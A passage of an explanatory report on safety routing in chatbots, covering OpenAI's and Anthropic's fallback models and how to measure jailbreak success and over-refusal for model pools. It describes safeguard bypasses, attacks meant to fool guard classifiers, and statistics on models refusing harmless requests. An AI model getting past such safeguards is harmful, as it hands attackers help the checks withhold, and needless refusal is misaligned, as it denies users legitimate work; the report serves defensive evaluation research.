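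In this design, an attacker can't steer a request to a weaker model, but can still try to make the guard judge the request harmless. If that works, the copy that answers never sees the safety rules. The automated attack adapted to the system's replies, but it wasn't designed specifically to fool the guard.

Later systems also adjust a single model to suit each request. *HiRoute* (2026) uses learned prompts instead of written instructions, combining a shared safety prompt with prompts for particular kinds of risk. In one test, a Mistral model using HiRoute refused 2.5% of harmless requests, compared with 18.0% and 40.5% under two earlier methods that also use a safety prompt.

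*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) describes a router that predicts whether the model is about to comply with a jailbreak or refuse needlessly, then adds a suitable reminder or none. During tuning, the method rejects any routing rule that does worse on jailbreaks or over-refusal than using no reminder, or that causes new refusals on more than 5% of the harmless requests the model normally answers. It then tests the chosen rule against the unmodified model on separate data.

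## Which chatbots already send risky requests to another model?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both used routing as a safety measure. OpenAI sent messages from distressed users to a model it expected to respond better, whereas Anthropic sends requests about subjects such as hacking and virology to a model that is less able to help.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

ChatGPT gained a router in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said the choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". The company trained the router on signals such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models manually.

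In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's router would send a conversation to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking if the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better.

Testing began later that September. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category than acute distress. Each switch applied to a single message. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but Turley mentioned no automatic notice.

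He was responding to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o, an older model that some of them preferred. Some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children and making the service worse, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*.

On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that ChatGPT would now send these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to the router. OpenAI said this faster model now did as well as GPT-5 Thinking on them.

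In December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that this also ended the special routing of sensitive conversations, partly because OpenAI considered the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, better at handling them. Cost and speed probably mattered too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reported that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, and cited a source who said that the long waits for answers reduced daily use. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

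OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and its release notes up to August announced no new routing for conversations that show distress. OpenAI said a better default model had removed much of the need for such routing. Similarly, a pool of models is useful only if it performs better than its best single model.

OpenAI has also routed risky requests to a model that is less capable at hacking. Its *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, to GPT-5.2. Users whose legitimate work set off the monitors could verify their identity to regain access. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool showed a notice when requests were rerouted. For developers using the newer GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes errors and suspended access instead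 of a switch to another model.

### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Separate classifiers detect risky requests to Fable and block it from answering them. At launch, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these requests instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

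Anthropic has since changed where it sends some risky requests and added similar rules to its Opus models. The table combines information from two of its help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, as they stood in October 2026.

| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
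|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both harmful and beneficial uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Some work on building advanced AI models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model answers | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. When this happens, Claude shows a notice, labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and stays on the Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

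Developers who build their own products on Fable have to enable the fallback themselves. If they don't, their software receives a refusal (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). When a classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text already written and Opus continues from there.

### Why use a weaker model instead of refusing?

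A fallback model makes false alarms less harmful, because an innocent user still gets an answer, usually a good one. Someone planning a cyberattack gets less capable help. Anthropic can therefore flag requests more readily than if every flag led to a refusal.

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm that flagging it would prevent, and C the cost of a false alarm to an innocent user. Flagging is worthwhile if:

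p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose Fable's help with a harmful request would do 100 units of harm, and refusing an innocent request would do 1 unit. Refusing is better than letting Fable answer once p, the probability that the request is harmful, exceeds about 1%. Now suppose that having Opus answer instead would do only 0.1 units of harm if the request is innocent and 20 units if it is harmful. Falling back to Opus prevents 80 units of harm when the request is harmful, so it is better than letting Fable answer once p exceeds about 0.12%. It therefore makes sense to flag many requests that are almost certainly innocent.

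With these invented numbers, though, refusing does less damage overall than falling back to Opus once p exceeds about 4%, because Opus can still do some harm. Opus has its own safeguards, which may refuse the request, and the scheme relies on them for the most dangerous requests.

Sending risky requests to a weaker model also brings no benefit if that model can do the same harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users on 12 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

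Anthropic took this as evidence that the jailbreak was minor, since it gave attackers nothing new. It also means that sending those requests to Opus 4.8 would withhold very little from an attacker unless Opus's own safeguards stopped them. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests.

No public figure shows how much harmful help gets through the fallback. Anthropic reported at launch that its classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. However, that test blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers.

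### How many harmless requests does it catch?

At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified flags and false alarms. The rate depends heavily on the user's work. Anthropic set Fable to fall back to another model for most biology and chemistry requests, so a biologist could expect constant fallbacks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, although Fable answered it normally soon afterwards.

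On 7 August, Anthropic announced a revised biology classifier, retrained on more detailed rules about harmless uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable could now answer more of the everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5.

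Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't say what share of dangerous requests the classifier misses. That share can't be calculated from the 85% fall in flagged requests. If the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one flags 150 of the same requests, the fall is 85% whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or only five. The revision clearly made Fable more useful, but its effect on safety is unknown without a separate test on harmful requests.

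Later versions reduced interventions further. Anthropic said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The founder of a routing company told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, as Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*. Flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. These percentages measure different things, so multiplying them wouldn't give the total fall since launch.

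### How this differs from a moving-target defence

Anthropic's fallback follows rules, so resending a refused request to Fable triggers the classifier again, as Bricken and colleagues warn developers. But an attacker who finds wording that the classifier misses reaches Fable every time, whereas a random pool of eight models would send the prompt to Fable one time in eight. The defence therefore depends almost entirely on the classifier and on Fable's own training to refuse.

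Anthropic also makes some repeated attempts more expensive by charging for certain requests that its classifiers block before Fable has written anything, including those flagged for biology. It says the aim of this new charge is to disrupt coordinated attacks. Innocent users also pay when their requests are blocked by mistake, so Anthropic limits the charge to subjects where false alarms are rarest.

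Both companies route only among their own models. Models from the same developer tend to share somewhat more mistakes, so a jailbreak that works on Fable may well work on Opus. Shared mistakes matter less for Anthropic's fallback than they would for the eight-chatbot system, because the fallback model only needs to be less capable of doing damage if it fails too.

That reasoning applies to hacking and biological weapons, where a more capable model adds to the danger. It doesn't apply to harms that any model can cause, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves. A weaker model might handle that conversation worse, which is why OpenAI routed users in distress to models it judged better at helping them.

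Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions choosing between models at random in its accounts of these safeguards, but outsiders can't rule out an undisclosed system. When GPT-5 came out, William Falcon of Lightning AI told Fortune (2025) that nobody outside OpenAI could be sure whether GPT-4 had already used a router.

### Should users know which model answered?

A moving-target defence works better if attackers don't know which model will answer, but users have good reasons to want that information. They may be paying for a particular model, comparing several, or trying to work out why an answer was poor.

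Anthropic tried secretly limiting Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, but abandoned the secrecy within about a day. According to the 319-page document that accompanied the model, Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, without users seeing the change (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It did not mention them in its launch announcement (*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*).

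AI researchers objected strongly. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling". In Interconnects, Lambert called the visible fallbacks frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated position. He objected mainly to being given worse answers without being told.

Anthropic apologised and switched to visible fallbacks for these requests as well. In an explanation reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic concluded that secrecy had been "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined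 the new classifiers.

Even a disclosed switch can be easy to miss. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether Fable or a lesser model was answering. One possible reason is that, in software built on Fable, the first fallback in a conversation usually carries a marker, but later replies that go straight to Opus do not. Developers have to check the usage record to be sure which model wrote each reply.

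With a random pool, how much disclosure helps an attacker depends on when the service chooses the model. If it draws a new model for every message and names that model only afterwards, the attacker still can't predict the next one. But the label does reveal which models a jailbreak defeats, and makes it easier to tell whether a change in wording helped. If the service assigns each user to one model permanently, the attacker can learn which model to study from a single label. An operator could instead disclose that answers come from a pool and list its members, without labelling individual replies. Users would then know how the service works, but not which model gave a bad answer.

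## How should attack success and over-refusal be measured for a pool of models?

Tests of chatbot defences usually report one attack success rate and sometimes one refusal rate. If a service may answer the same prompt differently each time, these rates mean little unless we know how the researchers counted successes and refusals.

### Counting attempts or counting goals

Suppose an attacker makes four attempts at each of five harmful goals. One service always uses the same model, which gives the same answer every time. The other picks a new model at random for each attempt. The results in the table are invented.

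| Harmful goal | Same model: successes | Random model: successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Average over attempts | 20% | 20% |
| Goals achieved at least once | 20% | 80% |
| Goals achieved every time | 20% | 0% |

The single model and the random pool both gave harmful answers to 20% of the attempts, but the attacker achieved one goal against the single model and four against the pool. If a goal counted as achieved only when every attempt succeeded, the pool would look perfectly safe.

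An attacker who can retry needs only one success per goal, so a test of a random pool should report N and the share of goals achieved at least once in N attempts. Researchers write this share as ASR@N, where ASR stands for attack success rate. ASR@1, the expected rate with one attempt per goal, is the average over attempts.

### Estimating success after many attempts

Measuring ASR@1000 directly for 159 harmful goals can take 159,000 attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from 100 attempts per goal.

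Putting each goal's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula underestimates the risk. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so its estimated chance of success stays at zero however many attempts (N) the attacker makes. If its true rate is 1 in 500, the attacker has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the results of the first n attempts per goal and then calculate:

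ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

A small fitted α means that many goals have success rates close to zero, so the share still unachieved shrinks slowly as attempts increase. (The paper states the reverse in one place, but its formula implies this.) For example, if an attacker achieves 60% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

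The researchers tried three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B and used two automated judges to decide which attempts succeeded. Their estimates of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, versus 12.04 for the obvious method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that relies on many random variations of a prompt started behind another attack but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

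The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it suits a pool that draws a model at random for every attempt but not a service that assigns each user to one model. It also predicts that the success rate will approach 100% with enough attempts, which is wrong if no model in the pool will ever fulfil some of the goals. Attacks on the hardened version of Llama 2 described earlier, for example, levelled off at 58%.

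### When the judge is wrong

Most large tests use another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. The judge's mistakes accumulate with the number of attempts, just as successful attacks do. If the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe answer, a test with 100 attempts per goal will record success on about 63% of goals, even if the system never gives a harmful answer.

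In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) examined how often such mistakes occur. They collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under attack, then compared four automated judges with those labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

These were hard cases because the researchers used only answers that another automated judge had already flagged. The judges would do better on a normal mix that includes plain refusals, but mistakes on flagged answers matter most because those answers determine the reported attack success rate.

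Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but often wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, one judge was right only 17% of the time, so judges too are prone to failing together.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest correcting for false alarms:

corrected rate = reported rate × share of flagged answers that people also call harmful

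If a judge reports success on 60% of goals and people confirm half of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 30%. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack that had looked most successful to last place. The same kind of attack, which relies on many variations, overtook its rival in the experiments by Feng and colleagues, so part of its apparent gain there may have been judge error. The correction leaves out harmful answers that the judge missed, so it can make a system look too safe.

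A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) gives the example of ten answers, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the judge flags each borderline answer half the time, the measured success rate can range from 70% to 100% for the same ten answers.

They tested four attacks on five models and counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten. This gave rates 12 to 24 percentage points lower than accepting a single verdict. The difference disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which made its verdicts repeatable. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered one attack's rate under the ten-verdict rule from 86% to 32%. (The paper's introduction says that a higher judge temperature inflates the rate, but its detailed results show a fall.)

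The random seed used to create an attack also changed its success rate, by up to 20 percentage points in most cases and by 50 in one. Keeping only jailbreaks that had already passed ten checks in a row raised their later success rate by 12 to 30 points. The precision of these figures is unclear because the main text refers to a set of ten prompts and the appendix to 1,000.

Monteuuis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the judge's temperature and the number of successes required at each stage. That would make studies easier to compare, but requiring a jailbreak to succeed every time would make a pool that picks models at random look safer than it is. A prompt that defeats four of eight models has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, but an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Requiring unanimous verdicts from the judge also misses real harm.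 If its verdicts were independent, a judge that flags a harmful answer 90% of the time would have only a 35% chance of flagging it ten times in a row. For a pool, it would be better to take the majority of several verdicts on each answer, then count any goal with at least one harmful answer as a successful attack.

The judge should also differ from the pool's filter. If the same guard model, with the same settings, screens the candidate answers and judges the final ones, the filter will already have discarded everything the judge would flag. The measured attack success rate will then be zero, even if users receive harmful answers that the guard can't recognise. A similar but separate judge would still miss some of the same harmful answers as the filter, so people need to check a sample of the answers that both models passed.

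Automated judges seem more dependable for measuring refusals than harmful compliance. When Al Hasan and Biswas compared judges from two model families, the judges gave very similar over-refusal rates but substantially different rates of harmful compliance.

### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Researchers measure over-refusal by collecting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and counting how many the system declines. Much of this work uses the same two collections.

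*XSTest* (2023) is a small, handwritten set of prompts. Its later version has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Some safe prompts use a word with two meanings, like "shoot" in the earlier question about taking a good photo. A matching unsafe prompt keeps much of the wording but changes the meaning, so a model that reacts only to alarming words will tend to refuse both. *XSTest* concluded that the models it tested were too sensitive to particular words and phrases.

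OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts. It used a language model to write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still looked suspicious, then used other models to remove any that remained harmful. This method produces far more prompts than people could write, but the screening models can miss harmful prompts, and refusing one of those is not an error.

The measured over-refusal rate depends on the prompt set. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of harmless prompts on XSTest and 11.12% on OR-Bench. An average can also hide higher refusal rates for prompts about particular groups. On another set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those about Jewish people.

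Fixed public prompt sets become less useful once developers start training models on them. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) therefore generates harmless prompts that are difficult for each model, then merges them into a set of 450,000. The merged set tests a pool more fairly than prompts designed to make one member refuse, because the other members would probably answer many of those and make the pool look unusually helpful.

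Results from text tests may not carry over to speech. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that accept audio and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.40%. The rates changed noticeably with the system prompt.

By contrast, recent Claude models refuse very few harmless text requests. Anthropic tested them on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows their results without a system prompt and with the one used on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A "safe response" here is one that doesn't help with the requested harm.

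| Model | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, Claude.ai | Safe responses to harmful requests, no system prompt | Safe responses to harmful requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Anthropic's system prompt made every model safer but also more likely to refuse. A pool has almost no room to improve on a model that refuses fewer than 1% of these harmless requests, although harder requests could reveal a larger gap. The balance between safety and over-refusal also varies by subject. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

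These figures describe the models without the additional classifiers that Anthropic uses in its products. Users also encounter the classifiers' false alarms, so the complete service may over-refuse more than the model alone. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers had to choose between scoring Fable 5 alone and scoring the service with its refusals and fallbacks. A pool should be tested as a complete service, and an empty response to a harmless request should count as an over-refusal.

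### How a refusal rate can fall without helping anyone

Suppose researchers send a system 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then change the system and repeat the test.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful requests: vague but safe reply | 8 | 58 |
| Harmful requests: harmful answer | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests: useful answer | 90 | 90 |
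| Refusal rate across all requests | 50% | 25% |

A system could halve its overall refusal rate just by replacing 50 refusals of harmful requests with vague replies. The ten innocent users it refused before would still get no help, so the lower rate wouldn't show a drop in over-refusal. The four-prompt test of the eight-chatbot system had this weakness, since nearly all the refusals it counted were responses to a harmful request.

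### Why "refused or answered" is too coarse

Some replies both refuse and cause harm. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose but gave specific details about injecting more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading could count such a reply as harmful, while a simple refusal detector might count it as a refusal. Other replies don't refuse but are useless. *XSTest* reports that one version of Llama 2 dismissed a question about blowing up a balloon as "not meaningful".

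Kim and Kumar use a five-level scale for refusals, running from a direct answer, through partial help and a standard refusal, to a reply that blocks even safe related requests or ends the conversation. But studies differ on which replies they count as acceptable. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that an existing judge mislabelled some partial refusals as full ones. They changed its instructions so that declining the main request but offering general guidance no longer counted as refusing. The human labellers for Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it supplied some relevant information, even with significant caveats. A cautious partial answer could therefore count as a refusal in one study, a helpful answer in another and a successful jailbreak in a third.

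OpenAI's safe-completion training makes such answers more common. Yuan and colleagues taught models to choose between three kinds of response:

- a full answer to a harmless request
- general guidance without dangerous detail
- a polite refusal with a brief reason and safer alternatives

They then measured safety and helpfulness separately. Each answer was rated safe or unsafe, and safe answers also received a helpfulness score from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, general safety information scores 2, partial help or a good alternative scores 3, and a full answer scores 4.

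On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than the older o3 model, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. In a separate comparison, people rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%, with the rest tied.

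GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training, so OpenAI also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. People rated 90% of answers from the safe-completion version as safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The safe-completion version was more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version in 30%. This is better evidence that safe-completion training improved helpfulness without reducing safety, although OpenAI designed and ran the test.

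The unsafe answers also differed in severity. On questions related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attack success rate that counts every unsafe answer equally would not show this difference.

Scoring helpfulness only on safe answers can make a less safe system look more helpful. Suppose system A gives five excellent answers (scored 4) and five harmful ones. System B gives the same five excellent answers but replaces the harmful ones with general safety information (scored 2). A's average helpfulness is 4 and B's is 3, because A's harmful answers are excluded. In OpenAI's test, the safer model also scored higher, so this problem doesn't explain the result. A comparison of pools should still report the share of all requests that received each kind of answer.

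Refusals are also becoming more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's decision to refuse but adds explanations and constructive alternatives. As such replies spread, the number of refusals will be a poorer measure of how well a service treats its users.

### A fair test of a pool

Researchers should mainly compare the pool with the best single model behind the same filter, chosen without looking at the test results. This is the honest baseline described earlier. Comparing a filtered pool with unfiltered models would credit the pool with protection that comes from the filter.

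Two further comparisons would show which parts of the pool help:

| Comparison system | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Best single model, one answer, same filter | The benefit of the complete pool |
| Best single model, eight answers, same filter | The benefit of different models beyond having more answers |
| Same pool and filter, always returning the top-scoring answer | The effect of choosing at random |

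Testers must adapt their attacks to each system, because reusing prompts that defeated the single model would favour the pool. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of them. A fair test should therefore assume that the attacker knows the models in the pool, the filter and the selection rule, but not the random draws. The attacker should have the same time and computing budget against the pool as against the single model.

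Researchers should state the number of attempts and report the share of the attacker's goals achieved after, for example, 1, 10 and 100. They should count every message sent to the service, including those it blocks, and report any practice on copies of the models separately. They should also test conversations, because a model can do well on single messages and still fail in longer exchanges. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt responded safely to 99.30% of single messages that might signal a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations, although the two tests were graded differently.

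The harmless half of the test needs both everyday requests and requests near the boundary of what the policy allows. People who don't know which system produced an answer should rate its accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Otherwise, a pool could lower its refusal rate by returning poor answers from weaker members.

The results should include cost and waiting time. Suppose a single model answers 95 of 100 harmless requests usefully at a cost of 1 unit per request, and a pool answers 96 at 8 units per request. The pool costs an extra 700 units for one more useful answer. An operator might get more from spending that money on a better filter.

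The test also needs enough trials. By the earlier calculation, about 300 independent trials with no successful attacks would show, with 95% confidence, that the attack success rate is below 1%. If the attack succeeds in one trial, the test needs 473 trials, and if it succeeds in two, the test needs 628. Each trial is a different harmful goal with the full number of attempts allowed. With 300 goals, 100 attempts per goal and eight models, the pool might have to generate as many as 240,000 answers.

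Showing that a pool is safer than a single model can take thousands of attack goals. If the true attack success rates were 2% for the single model and 1% for the pool, a test would need about 2,300 goals per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same goals for both systems can reduce that number if the systems tend to fail on the same ones.

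No published test of a multi-model chatbot defence appears to meet all these conditions. Bhatti and Vaddina chose their baseline without using the test results, but they used fixed requests and designed their router to minimise only harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed built attacks for each safeguard and counted refusals of harmless requests, but they used 100 harmful goals and protected one model at a time.
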